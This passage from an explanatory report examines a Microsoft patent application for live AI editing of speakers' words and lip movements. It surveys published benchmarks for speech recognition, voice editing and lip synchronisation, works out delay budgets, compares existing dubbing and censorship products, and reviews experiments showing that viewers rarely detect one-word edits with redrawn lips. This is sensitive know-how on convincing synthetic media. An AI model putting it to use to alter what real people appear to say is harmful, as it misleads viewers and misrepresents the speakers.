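The delay calculation doesn't apply here, because the event is over and the software can take as long as it needs. In a live edit, the real performance surrounds the altered word. A system that generated all 5,400 frames of a three-minute summary, at 30 frames a second, would be using what Fora Soft calls avatar generation. It wouldn't have to match gestures to a recording or hide joins with real footage, so in some ways the summary would be easier to make convincing than a live edit.

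Microsoft may describe this system without claiming it. The basic US filing fee covers 20 claims, up to three of them independent. Microsoft filed exactly 20, so the application could include a third independent claim on summary videos alongside the two on live video.

In Microsoft's version of a lecture summary, the lecturer would appear to give the summary in person. Suppose a doctor says in a 40-minute talk that a drug "seems to help some patients, though the trial was small", and the script shortens this to "the drug helps patients". The video would show the doctor making the stronger claim in their own voice. Written summaries also leave things out, but their readers know that someone else may have written them and could blame the summariser for the missing caution.

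## What laboratory tests show about each step

News reports on Microsoft's application include no measurements of speed or accuracy, but researchers have tested other systems that perform the main steps it describes. Their results give a rough idea of which parts of the design are feasible.

In 2019 Ohad Fried and colleagues built a system that let users change what a person in a video appeared to say by editing the transcript. It needed about an hour of footage of that person to find suitable mouth shapes. Wav2Lip (2020) could redraw the mouth of a speaker it had not been trained on to match any audio. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) cites transcript-based audio editors going back to EditSpeech in 2021. VoiceCraft (2024), which also works on audio, could insert words in a new speaker's voice using only the recording being edited as a sample. Newer systems are more accurate than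 VoiceCraft and produce better pictures than Wav2Lip, although Wav2Lip was still the fastest in two comparisons from 2026.

### Transcribing live speech and finding fillers

Researchers usually measure transcription by the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In a low-delay configuration, words appeared on screen less than 0.3 seconds after the speaker finished them. With a built-in delay of 0.4 seconds, the English word error rate was 13.38%, compared with 11.78% when the software had the whole recording.

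At 150 words a minute, those rates mean about 20 errors a minute when working live and 18 when not, so working live causes only a small share of the errors. The test recordings were Alibaba's own, and easier speech would probably give lower rates. Most errors also wouldn't trigger an edit, because most words don't need one. But an hour of live speech would contain about 1,200 errors, and if 1% of them led an agent to change a word it should have left alone, the viewer would hear 12 false edits.

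The delay comes from computing and from waiting for more speech before deciding on a word. *asr_eval* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, measures the two separately. A faster processor shortens only the computing time. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) points out that the lookahead developers usually report is only a nominal limit. The paper instead measures the time from the end of each word to the moment the software commits to it. This measure covers only correctly recognised words, so software tuned for speed alone could score better by skipping difficult ones.

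Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, can also supply the start and end times of each word, and *WhisperPipe* (2026) describes a way to use it on live speech. Early guesses can change as more speech arrives, so the software finalises a word only when successive guesses roughly match. Microsoft's agent would have to wait until then before editing anything.

Fillers are a particular problem because developers train most recognisers to produce clean text. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) used Whisper on recordings of people showing hesitation, and only 7% of the transcripts contained any filler. An agent that read those transcripts would find very few "ums" to remove. The missing fillers leave gaps between the timestamps, but a gap could also be a breath or silent pause.

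One solution is a recogniser that writes down everything, the subject of *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026). Another is a separate filler detector. The same paper cites PodcastFillers, a dataset of 145 hours of podcasts with 35,000 labelled fillers. Its creators combined a recogniser with a speech detector and a classifier. The dataset averages about four fillers a minute, a third of the rate of the speaker in the earlier example, who says "um" every 5 seconds.

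There is less evidence on stuttering. *Smooth Operators* (2025) presents a language model that uses the audio and an imperfect transcript to identify stutters and other disfluencies and when they occur. The model outperformed earlier systems on VCTK-TTS, but the stuttering in that dataset is synthetic. According to the paper, the field also has too little labelled data.

### Replacing a word in the speaker's own voice

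VoiceCraft is a good example of how speech editing works. To replace the tour guide's "y'all" with "everyone", it would do the following:

1. Alignment software matches the transcript to the recording and finds where "y'all" starts and ends.
2. An audio codec, which is software that compresses sound, turns the recording into numerical codes. There are 50 steps for each second of sound and four codes in each step.
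3. The editor cuts out the codes for "y'all" and moves the gap to the end of the sequence, so that the model processes the speech on both sides of the gap before filling it.
4. The model generates codes for the new word, one step at a time, until it produces a stop code. If "everyone" lasts half a second, this takes 25 steps.
5. The codec turns the codes back into sound, and the new word goes into the gap.

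The model uses the surrounding speech as its voice sample, which also gives it the guide's pace and the traffic noise. This would help with strangers, for whom Microsoft's system would have no earlier recordings. But the model needs some of the speech that follows the word, so a live version would have to wait for it. The new word's length also depends on when the model produces the stop code, so the system couldn't know exactly how an edit would change the viewer's delay until it had generated the sound.

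Some newer editors regenerate the whole sentence instead of filling a gap, which can alter words that should stay the same. *CosyEdit* (2026) describes a fix in which software restores the original audio everywhere outside the edit and blends the joins with a brief cross-fade.

*EditVoice* (2026) compares editors of both kinds. In the table, the error rate measures how much a transcript of the edited speech differs from the intended text. A voice similarity of 1 would be a perfect match, and the naturalness score is a computer estimate of how listeners would rate the speech out of 5.

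| Editor | Method | Word error rate | Voice similarity | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VoiceCraft | Fills a gap | 5.89% | 0.973 | 3.34 |
| SSR-Speech | Fills a gap | 4.75% | 0.986 | 3.36 |
| EditVoice | Fills a gap | 4.40% | 0.981 | 3.35 |
| CosyEdit | Regenerates the sentence | 3.94% | 0.973 | 3.24 |
| EditVoice | Regenerates the sentence | 4.67% | 0.975 | 3.50 |
| Ming-UniAudio | Regenerates the sentence | 10.40% | 0.969 | 3.22 |

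CosyEdit's error rate is a third lower than VoiceCraft's, but SSR-Speech matches the speaker's voice most closely. Filling a gap is probably the better method for Microsoft's purpose, because the video still shows the guide saying all the other words at their original times. *AST* (2026) introduces a test of how well editors preserve that timing. It reports that editors adapted from text-to-speech models tend to trade timing against naturalness, while purpose-built editors often degrade the speech around the edit.

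These tests supply the intended text in advance, whereas Microsoft's agent would have to rely on a live transcript.

Generating the sound quickly may be easier. *StreamWise* reports that Kokoro, a small text-to-speech model, produced a second of speech in under a millisecond on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. But Kokoro uses preset voices, and larger models take longer.

### Redrawing the mouth

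Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSync*, describe a lip synchronization model that replaces only a small part of each frame. It finds the face, crops the picture around it and blanks out a rectangle over the mouth. The model then receives the intact frame, the blanked frame, and the sound from five frames before to five frames after. It generates a new face in a single pass, and the software pastes only the mouth rectangle back into the video. For each pixel:

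final frame = (1 − m) × original frame + m × generated frame

Here m is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it, so everything outside the mouth area stays exactly as the camera recorded it.

Such a model is hard to train because almost no pairs of videos show the same person in the same pose saying different things. Developers usually hide the mouth in a real frame and train the model to restore it from the sound. They also supply a picture of the same person from another moment, since the model could copy the mouth from the original frame. But when the model edits a real video, it receives the original frame with the old mouth shape still in it, which training has not prepared it to handle.

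Luo and colleagues solve this by having the model generate its own training examples. It redraws a real frame to match unrelated speech, producing a picture with the right pose but the wrong mouth shape. The model then learns to recover the real frame from that picture and the correct audio. Software discards poor examples, mixes the rest with ordinary training data and repeats the process. On HDTF, a standard set of real talking-face videos, this raised a measure of facial identity from 0.467 to 0.576.

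Researchers measure synchronization with SyncNet, a program that scores how well mouth movements match the sound. Luo and colleagues report that LiveSync scored 9.138 on the HDTF video dataset, against 8.419 for Wav2Lip, the best of the nine other systems they tested. LiveSync took 3.1 times as long as Wav2Lip but generated a face with three times the width and height. LatentSync, an older and much slower system, produced better pictures than LiveSync.

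A high SyncNet score doesn't guarantee convincing lip movements. In *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026), Wav2Lip's output scored 8.56 on HDTF, higher than the real videos' 7.95. But people who rated the synchronization of a mixed set of clips gave Wav2Lip 3.43 out of 5. They gave the larger of the paper's own models 4.38, though its SyncNet score was only 7.59. Scores also vary between papers. LatentSync gets 8.10 on HDTF in *Lip Forcing*, 6.81 in Luo and colleagues' paper, and 4.99 in *ComplexSync* (Cai, Ma and Huang, 2026), so scores can be compared safely only within a single paper.

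Speed varies far more than these scores do. Replacing "y'all" with "everyone" takes 15 new frames plus five reworked frames on each side, for a total of 25. The last column of the table shows the time this would take, calculated from the published speeds.

| System | Frames per second | Source of the speed | Time for 25 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wav2Lip | 479.60 | Cho and colleagues, H100 | 0.05 seconds |
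| EfficientSync | 166 | Its developers, one GPU | 0.15 seconds |
| ComplexSync | 72.73 | Cai and colleagues | 0.34 seconds |
| Lip Forcing, small | 31.58 | Cho and colleagues, H100 | 0.8 seconds |
| Lip Forcing, large | 15.11 | Cho and colleagues, H100 | 1.7 seconds |
| LatentSync | 3.23 | Cho and colleagues, H100 | 7.7 seconds |
| X-Dub | 0.91 | Cho and colleagues, H100 | 27 seconds |

Translation requires redrawing the mouth in nearly every frame, so the model has to keep up with the video. The small Lip Forcing model barely keeps up at 30 frames a second, and the large one can't. Even the large model would be fast enough for an occasional one-word edit, because it could catch up before the next edit.

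The published speeds leave out work that a live system would have to do. Cho and colleagues don't count the time spent finding the face, preparing the audio or pasting the result back, and their software processes the sound of the whole clip before it starts. Luo and colleagues leave out steps that can be done in advance, which is seldom possible in a live broadcast. *EfficientSync* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is fast because it warps real pictures of the speaker's mouth, but it first searches the video for the sharpest and most varied ones. A live system could search the broadcast so far, but it would have few pictures to choose from when a new speaker had just begun.

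Cho and colleagues also report a delay of less than a millisecond before the first frame, which appears to be a mistake in the units. Their table lists 0.32 for the small model and 213.72 for a slow one that generates 0.38 frames a second. An 81-frame clip takes 213 seconds at that speed, so the column must be in seconds. The small model's delay is therefore about a third of a second, which is still short.

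### Translating speech live

A live translator must repeatedly decide whether it has heard enough to continue. *Babelfish* (2026), a model that turns spoken English into Chinese text and the reverse, makes this decision every 0.32 seconds. Ordinary translations are poor training material for the model because they don't show how early a translator could safely have produced each part.

Older systems translate speech with a chain of separate models for recognition, translation and speech generation. *NaturalFlow* (2026) notes that errors and delays can build up along such a chain, and that newer systems translate more directly. It also argues that researchers have focused on quality and delay and given too little attention to the awkward silences that live translation leaves between phrases. Those silences would be an extra problem for Microsoft, because the speaker's mouth in the altered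 video would have to stay closed while the real speaker kept talking.

*DIAL-S2ST* (2026) reports two measures of lag, the average delay of the translation and how long it continues after the speaker stops. A translation with a low average delay could still leave listeners with a long wait at the end of a sentence. The paper also compares the original and translated voices.

Hussein and Albasiri (2026), in *All In Good Time*, tested a system that translates Spanish, German and French speech and tries to keep the speaker's voice. Letting the software decide when to wait cut the delay by 26% compared with a fixed rule, and the delay was up to 38.8% shorter than in existing systems. A 38.8% cut would save almost 2 seconds of a 5-second delay but less than 1 second of a 2-second delay. Meta put the delay of its Seamless streaming translator at around two seconds when it released the model in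 2023.

### Running all the models together

*StreamWise*, the Microsoft Research paper on generating several media at once, comes closest to showing what is needed to run these models as one service. Its main test generated a 10-minute video podcast from a document. A language model wrote the script, other models produced the voices and pictures, and another matched the faces to the speech. Generating images and video took over 99% of the GPU time.

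| Hardware | Picture quality | Wait before smooth playback | Cost of 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 A100 GPUs | High | 3.7 hours | Under $25 |
| 64 A100 GPUs | High | 2 minutes | About $25 |
| 256 A100 and 64 H200 GPUs | High | Under 22 seconds | About $45 |
| Varies | Low (320 × 200 pixels) | Under 3 seconds | Under $5 |
| Varies | Low at first, then high | Under 3 seconds | Under $50 |

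The paper's abstract gives 1.4 hours for the cheapest setup, not 3.7. The paper also reports a start in under a second, but the system achieves this by showing a title slide for half a second while it prepares the first scene.

With eight GPUs, the first frame was ready after about two minutes. Smooth playback had to wait for hours because the server made video much more slowly than it plays. The researchers calculate the wait like this:

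wait = the larger of (time to first frame) and (time per frame × number of frames − length of the video)

A 10-minute video at 24 frames a second has 14,400 frames. If the server takes 0.05 seconds to make each frame, it needs 720 seconds to make 600 seconds of video, so the viewer has to wait two minutes at the start. That works for a podcast of known length, but a live broadcast may have no fixed end, and with a model this slow the viewer would fall another 12 seconds behind every minute.

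Microsoft's live design needs much less computing than this. *StreamWise* also lists dubbing as a use but gives detailed costs only for podcasts. Its hardware prices allow a rough estimate for lip synchronization alone. Eight H100s cost $43.16 an hour on a long reservation, or about $5.40 each, and the small Lip Forcing model needs one H100 per video. Redrawing a speaker's mouth continuously would therefore cost about $5.40 an hour for each version. All 1,280 combinations of settings from the earlier example would cost about $6,900 an hour, which a national broadcaster could afford but a university streaming a lecture probably couldn't.

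### Adding up the delays

The table estimates the delay needed to replace "y'all" on a server. The viewer's video has to run far enough behind the event for the system to finish the replacement before the first altered frame is due.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the first altered frame to the end of "y'all" | 0.5 | Earlier example |
| Transcribing the word | 0.3 | *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, H100 |
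| Waiting for two or three more words of context | 1.0 | Assumption |
| Deciding, with an answer of about ten tokens (pieces of words) | 0.4 | Speed of the Gemma 3 language model in *StreamWise*, A100 |
| Generating the new word | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Redrawing 25 frames | 0.8 | Cho and colleagues, H100 |
| Finding the face and pasting in the mouth | 0.3 | Assumption |
| Sending data to the server and back | 0.35 | *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) |
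| **Total** | **4.15** | |

The total is well within Microsoft's range of about 1 to 10 seconds, but almost half of it is based on assumptions. If the agent waited 5 seconds for context instead of 1, the total would be 8.15 seconds, which is still within the range. Getting close to 1 second would be much harder, because the other steps alone take more than 3 seconds.

*Wan-Streamer v0.1* shows that generation can be faster. Its single model takes in and produces language, sound and video, and responds in about 0.55 seconds, including network delay. But the model generates its own side of a conversation, so it doesn't have to match a real person's voice and face before and after a cut.

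The estimate leaves little room for shortening speech. The earlier delay example allowed 2 seconds for processing. If the system needs 4.15 seconds instead, a viewer who starts 5 seconds behind has only 0.85 seconds to spare, enough to cut two "ums" of 0.4 seconds each.

Translation takes 2 seconds, by Meta's figure. The small Lip Forcing model works on 12 frames at a time, so it needs another 0.48 seconds to collect the sound at 25 frames a second and 0.38 seconds to generate the pictures. With the same allowances for the face and the network, the total is about 3.5 seconds, which is also within the range. A long German sentence could raise the total well past 10 seconds.

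Running these steps on a phone is much harder. The small Lip Forcing model uses 8.78 gigabytes of GPU memory, about as much memory as many phones have in total. Even Kokoro, a much smaller model, took half a second to produce a second of speech on a 350-watt server processor.

If a phone could run these lip models at a twentieth of their published speeds, which is probably optimistic, the small Lip Forcing model would take 16 seconds to redraw the 25 frames, too long for Microsoft's range, and EfficientSync would take 3 seconds. With EfficientSync and no trip to a server, the whole edit would take about 6 seconds if every other step were as fast as on a data-centre GPU, which is unlikely. A phone might therefore manage an occasional one-word edit with a light model. It couldn't redraw the mouth for continuous translation, because EfficientSync would produce only about 8 frames a second and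 each minute of video would take three minutes. AR glasses have smaller batteries and less room for cooling, so they would probably have to pass the work to a phone or a server.

### How live television differs from the tests

Most lip synchronization tests use one person who faces the camera in steady light. Cai and colleagues built a harder test of over 200 videos, some real and some AI-generated, with covered faces, moving backgrounds and changing light. The SyncNet score of KeySync, an older system, fell from 6.41 on HDTF to 1.67 on this test. MuseTalk's score fell from 4.36 to 2.83, but LatentSync's rose from 4.99 to 6.73.

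Microphones and hands often cover part of a speaker's mouth on television. Viewers will notice at once if the software paints lips over a microphone. Cai and colleagues measured how closely the outline of the covering object in the edited video matched the original. Their system scored 95.2%, LatentSync 93.1% and MuseTalk 78.8%.

In examples from Luo and colleagues, several systems produced no output for some faces that were in profile or partly covered. If the mouth is completely out of view, only the sound has to change. Luo and colleagues also list lost face tracking and camera cuts as problems for lip synchronization. Software that smooths the mouth from frame to frame can carry an error across a cut into the next shot. Microsoft's delay should help with cuts, since the system would have the frames after the cut before it had to show the edit.

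When several people are on screen, the system also has to work out whose mouth to change. In an interview with a politician, a mistake would make the interviewer silently mouth the politician's new word. When two people talk at once, the system would have to separate their voices and replace a word in one without altering the other. Tests with a single face and a single voice don't measure either ability.

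Crowd noise makes words harder to recognise and new sound harder to match to the original. *SpeechEditBench* (2026), a bilingual speech-editing test, treats replacing words, changing stress and removing noise as separate tasks. A one-word edit at a rally would have to get both the word and its stress right while keeping the crowd noise, including any cheer that started halfway through the word. Hussein and Albasiri's translation results come from CVSS, a dataset based on volunteers reading single sentences aloud, which is very different from a shouted speech.

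Errors in separate steps also add up. If the transcript, the choice of word, the voice and the mouth were each right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right in only 81% of edits. At 12 edits a minute, more than two edits each minute would contain an error. The system could reduce this by leaving a word unchanged whenever any model's confidence was low, and leaving in an "um" would make almost no difference to the viewer.

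## What existing products already do

Radio stations began altering live speech in the 1920s, when some American stations had an engineer play classical music throughout a broadcast, ready to put it on air if a speaker said something unwelcome. The podcast 99% Invisible reports that stations widely adopted this method after an incident involving the actress and playwright Olga Petrova, and that the speakers they worried about included feminists and communists.

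Broadcasters already bleep out forbidden words in live programmes. They send the programme out a few seconds late, so that a person listening for those words has time to press a button before the audience hears them. In 2008, ABC News' *Microsoft's New 'What the @#%$*' Censorship Patent* gave the usual delay on live television as seven seconds. The broadcaster decides what to cover, and everyone hears the same version and can tell from the bleep that it was edited.

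### Microsoft's 2004 design for automatic censoring

Microsoft applied for a patent on automating the censor's job in October 2004, and the patent office granted it four years later as US 7,437,290. Danieli (2008), in *Automatic censorship of audio data for broadcast*, gives voice chat in online games as an example of where it would be impractical to employ people to listen. The software would work like this:

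1. A speech recogniser lists the sounds the speaker may have made, with a probability and a start and end time for each. If someone says "please be quite sure", the candidates for the first word include "pleas" and "plea".
2. The software compares these candidates with a list of banned words and phrases.
3. If the probability of a match is above a threshold, the software alters the word.
4. If the speaker keeps using banned words, the software lowers the threshold.

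Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold starts at 80% and the recogniser gives a mumbled word a 70% chance of being a swear word. The software will let the word through. If the speaker then swears several times and the threshold drops to 60%, the software will censor the same mumble. Danieli accepts that a lower threshold will catch some innocent words, and would also set lower thresholds for more offensive words. All four independent claims include the falling threshold, so a censor with a fixed threshold would fall outside the patent.

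The software could silence a word, turn its volume down, bleep it or replace it. To replace a word, it would build an acceptable one from sounds the speaker had made earlier, turning "God" into "gosh" and "damn" into "darn". So Microsoft had described replacing live speech in the speaker's own voice two decades before the new application, though without changing the picture.

Danieli says replacement words would suit a film soundtrack, but a bleep might be better for a live interview because it makes clear that the person swore. Danieli also says politicians should be responsible for their own choice of words, so the software would censor only the most objectionable ones. The new design could hide the original word in both cases, since viewers might hear a mild word and see lips that match it.

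Whoever provides the censored audio would set the policy. The software could run on a listener's device, but Danieli generally prefers a central computer that produces one version for the whole audience. Danieli says an early version was tested but doesn't give its accuracy. The patent doesn't show that Microsoft ever sold such a censor.

The older application became public in May 2006, so an examiner can use it against Microsoft's own later claims. It describes live detection, replacement words and censoring adjusted to the expected audience, but it doesn't describe storing a profile of an individual viewer or redrawing mouths. It is unknown whether Topgyal cited it. The patent has probably expired, because US patents normally last 20 years from filing.

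### Cutting fillers from a finished file

Removing "um" from a recording is now routine. Adobe Premiere Pro, a professional video editor, can find filler words in a transcript and let the user delete them all at once. *AI-assisted removal of filler words from video recordings*, a post by Daily, which makes video tools for developers, explains the code behind a small demonstration. The demonstration extracts the sound, transcribes it with a start and end time for each word, cuts out the fillers and joins the remaining clips. The process can take a couple of minutes.

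The demonstration removes a fixed list of five fillers: "um", "uh", "eh", "mmhm" and "mm-mm". The list sensibly omits "you know", but including "mmhm" is risky. If an interviewer asks "Did you sign it?" and the guest answers "Mmhm", the software would delete the answer. The software also joins the clips without redrawing anything, so the speaker's head can jump at each cut.

Daily tried two speech recognisers, and neither let it remove every filler word. Whisper was more likely to cut into real words, while Deepgram, a commercial service, seemed to miss more fillers.

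Such errors matter less in a recording, because a person can watch the result and restore a clipped word before publishing it, whereas live viewers would hear the mistake. With a recording, the software can also process a whole sentence before deciding whether "you know" is a filler. Recordings also avoid a problem with live video, where cutting fillers uses up the delay.

### Live clean-up and translation in Teams

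Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, already alters live sound and video. Microsoft says it uses AI to cancel echo, suppress background noise, enhance distorted speech, adjust brightness and soften the picture. Teams does this processing locally. It covers noise, the simplest category in the new application, but does not change the speaker's words.

Teams also has a translation feature, Interpreter, which is the closest live product to Microsoft's second independent claim. A participant chooses a language and hears a translated voice over the original, with a slider to balance the two. Microsoft lists ten languages: English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Mandarin, Italian, German, French, Korean and "Taiwanese". "Taiwanese" probably means Mandarin as spoken in Taiwan, since *Converse naturally across languages with consecutive interpretation* (Lee, 2026) lists Traditional Chinese in its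 place.

| | Simultaneous mode | Consecutive mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the translation plays | While the speaker talks | After the speaker finishes |
| Who hears it | Each person who turns it on | Everyone |
| Languages in one meeting | Any of the ten | Two |
| Maximum participants | 1,000 | 50 |

In simultaneous mode, the software turns speech into English text, translates that into the listener's language and generates a voice. German speech is therefore translated into English before French, which can lose information. German and French both have a formal and an informal "you" ("Sie" and "du" in German, "vous" and "tu" in French), but English doesn't, so the French translation may not preserve the speaker's choice.

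Microsoft gives no figure for the delay, but warns that a translation may take longer than the original speech. In a meeting, Teams shows an indicator while others are still listening to a translation, so that speakers can pause before continuing. This wouldn't help with a televised speech, because a politician won't pause for viewers whose French translation has fallen behind.

When Interpreter translates a speaker, an indicator appears on the speaker's video for everyone in the meeting, including people who haven't turned Interpreter on. Speakers can choose between an imitation of their own voice and a standard automated one, though the imitation is on by default if their organisation's administrator has enabled it. Published accounts of the new patent application describe no such choice for the speaker.

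The product also doesn't do everything Microsoft wants to patent. Its help pages don't mention changing the speaker's lip movements, and Interpreter doesn't work in town halls or webinars, the Teams formats that most resemble a broadcast. A meeting recording contains only the original sound, so a listener who suspects a mistranslation can check what the speaker said but can't replay the translation.

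Google Meet introduced speech translation in May 2025, at first only between English and Spanish. Qureshi (2026) writes in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* that YouTube is adding real-time dubbing to live broadcasts. Küstür (2026), citing YouTube's announcement in *YouTube Live anlık çeviri sunacak*, reports that tests will start in early 2027 and notes that the delay and accuracy are still unknown. YouTube has a strong reason to try, since viewers outside the streamer's country account for more than 40% of live stream watch time.

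### Dubbing with matched lips

Translation of recorded video is much further along. In February 2026, YouTube announced in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* that it was opening its dubbing tool to everyone, with 27 languages. In December 2025, an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least 10 minutes of dubbed video.

Google's *Use automatic dubbing* lists 20 languages that an English video can be dubbed into, but only English and Indonesian for a Korean video. According to Rijo's *Explaining auto dubbing* (2026), dubbing systems keep the new voice in time with the picture by looking for a translation of roughly the right length, then stretching or compressing the generated speech to fit. YouTube won't dub a video if the speech is so fast that the dub would be unlistenable.

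YouTube turns dubbing on by default for eligible channels. Creators can turn it off or check each dub before publishing it. They can't edit a dub, so if it contains a wrong word, they have to either leave it or withdraw the whole track. YouTube is building tools for adjusting dubs (YouTube, 2026).

Viewers can switch back to the original sound and tell YouTube which languages they prefer to hear. Before it introduced that setting, YouTube chose a default language from each person's watch history. This is a simple viewer profile, partly stated and partly inferred, so two people can open the same video and hear it in different languages. Unlike Microsoft's design, YouTube uses the profile only to choose a language and doesn't change what the speaker says based on the viewer's age or religion.

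Ordinary YouTube dubs don't change the picture, according to PPC Land's *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6M daily viewers, expands to 27 languages*. An experimental version also redraws the lips, but only on select channels. Android Authority's *After auto-dubbing, YouTube is toying with automatic lip-syncs* (2025) reported that YouTube planned to test it in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and might charge for it.

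YouTube marks dubbed videos as "auto-dubbed" in the description. Google mentions no separate label for redrawn lips, so a viewer could know that the voice is artificial and still assume that the mouth is real. A French speaker watching an American cooking channel will probably guess that something is odd, but the missing label would matter more if the software had changed one English word to another.

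Meta has taken lip matching further into everyday use. Rijo describes its translation tool for Reels, the short recorded videos on Facebook and Instagram. The tool copies the creator's voice and can also redraw the lips. Meta launched it in August 2025 for English and Spanish and added Hindi and Portuguese in October. It handles at most two speakers, who mustn't talk over each other. Creators have to opt in, and viewers see the label "Translated with Meta AI" and can select "Don't translate".

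Descript, a video editor, sells lip matching to people who publish their videos elsewhere. Descript's *Lip sync* advises users to leave lip matching until the end, because any later change to the project means translating it again and paying for more AI credits. This is a minor inconvenience with a recording, but users can't follow that advice with live video because it has no final version to wait for.

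### A patent on adapting meetings to each participant

Microsoft also owns a patent on using personal profiles in live meetings, US 12,074,928, granted in 2024. According to Verdict, a business news site, the software reads a participant's settings about physical characteristics, which might include poor hearing. During the meeting, it scans the sound, video and shared content for anything likely to cause that person difficulty. If someone plays a clip without captions, the software could generate subtitles and show them only on the device of the participant who needs them. It first checks how often it has made such corrections, to avoid interrupting too much.

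Like claim 1 of the new application, this method scans live media and uses a profile to change what one person receives. But the subtitles add information without changing the speech, so the participant can compare them with the original or ignore them. The software can also report problems afterwards to the people whose devices caused them, so a presenter could learn to add captions next time. A speaker whose "ums" were removed from what someone else hears would get no such report.

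In August 2024 Microsoft also filed a continuation, a further application based on the same description. According to Prosecution Insights' *Automated Media Event Detection and Corrective Actions for Communication Sessions* (2026), it received a final rejection for obviousness in March 2026. The examiner found the participant profile and the monitoring of a live conference in a document published in 2021, and combined that document with others to reject the claims. The decision doesn't affect the granted patent, and a different examiner is handling the speech-editing application, but the rejection suggests that a profile alone is unlikely to make claim 1 new.

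### Which parts of the proposal exist

The live products above change the sound of speech, and the ones that redraw lips work on recordings. In the table, "none" means that none of these products does the job, but other companies may well sell one that does.

| Part of the proposal | Live | Recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing noise and echo | Teams | Common in editing software |
| Hiding swear words | Broadcasters' bleeps | Common in editing software |
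| Removing fillers | None | Premiere Pro, Daily's demonstration |
| Replacing one word in the speaker's voice | None, though Danieli describes it | Loom, for customers' names |
| Translating into a generated voice | Teams; Google Meet; YouTube plans tests for early 2027 | YouTube, Meta, Descript |
| Translating and redrawing the lips | None | Meta, Descript, select YouTube channels |
| Choosing the language for each viewer | Teams | YouTube |
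| Changing words to suit a viewer's age, religion or education | None | None |
| Correcting a speaker's facts in the speaker's own voice | None | None |

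## What experiments on viewers show

No live product yet replaces a spoken word and redraws the speaker's lips to match, so researchers have had no viewers of such edits to study. Experiments on delayed sound, doctored recordings, hesitation and AI labels provide indirect evidence. In most of the detection experiments, participants knew that some of the material might be fake, which probably made them more alert than ordinary viewers.

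### How far sound and lips can drift apart

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, recommends limits on the time gap between sound and picture in BT.1359, *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998). The ITU based these limits on tests with viewers in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. The table converts them to frames.

| Average limit | Time | Frames at 25 per second | Frames at 30 per second |
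| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers notice early sound | 45 milliseconds | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Viewers notice late sound | 125 milliseconds | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Early sound becomes unacceptable | 90 milliseconds | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Late sound becomes unacceptable | 185 milliseconds | 4.6 | 5.6 |

People probably tolerate late sound better than early sound because they are used to it. Sound travels much more slowly than light, so a voice from 43 metres away arrives about 125 milliseconds after the lip movement.

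Because of these limits, Microsoft's system would have to change the length of the picture along with the sound. In the tour guide example, "everyone" lasts 200 milliseconds longer than "y'all". If the system lengthened only the sound, the rest of the guide's speech would be late by that amount, just past the limit for late sound. Cutting a 400-millisecond "um" from the sound alone would make the rest early by the same amount, more than four times the limit for early sound.

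In the usual test the ITU describes, at least 15 people watch a newsreader. The figures date from the era of tube televisions and describe a constant timing error. A badly timed one-word edit might put the lips out of sync for only half a second, which viewers could miss more easily.

Even viewers who notice bad timing may not suspect an edit. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 355 American adults each watched one of four versions of an educational video about viruses. In one version the sound ran a second late, more than five times the ITU's limit. Only 41% of the people who saw that version said the video had been digitally altered, and 37% didn't know. Among those who saw the original, 10% said it had been altered. Some viewers of the delayed version may have blamed a technical fault.

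Lip movements also influence which sounds people hear. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald played the syllable "ba" over film of a mouth saying "ga", and most adults reported hearing "da". The McGurk effect, as this is now called, usually persists when people know about it, though some people experience it much more strongly than others.

If software replaces "damn" with "darn" but leaves the picture alone, the speaker's lips close for an "m" while the sound track has an "n", and some viewers may still hear something like "damn". Redrawing the lips would remove the conflict, but it would also give viewers false visual evidence for the new word. This matters most in a noisy room, where people rely more on what they see. However, demonstrations of the McGurk effect mostly use single syllables, and in a full sentence the other words help people work out what they heard.

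### Noticing a change of one or two words

Redrawn lips make a false sound track much harder to detect. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, asked ten people to judge clips lasting less than seven seconds. The participants recognised 87% to 88% of the fakes in which only the sound was new, but only 35% to 37% of those in which Wav2Lip, a lip synchronization model from 2020, had also redrawn the mouth. They called about 8% of the genuine clips fake, so they did better than guessing even with the redrawn fakes. The sample was very small, and the researchers replaced all the speech in each fake.

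A shorter edit can escape notice even if the lip movements are unchanged. Alali and Theodorakopoulos (2025), in *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio*, showed six videos to 148 people in Britain and the United States. In four of them, a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice replaced a word or a few words. Viewers could answer "real", "fake" or "partially fake". The table averages the two edited clips of each kind.

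| Video | "Real" | "Fake" | "Partially fake" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited, face close to the camera | 64.5% | 11.5% | 24% |
| Edited, face far from the camera | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| Unaltered, face close to the camera | 69% | 10% | 21% |

Viewers in Alali and Theodorakopoulos's experiment suspected some kind of fakery in 35.5% of their answers about the edited close-ups and in 31% of their answers about the unaltered video, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This comparison is more useful than the low number of correct answers, which Alali and Theodorakopoulos emphasise. It is based on three clips, so one unusual clip could have distorted it.

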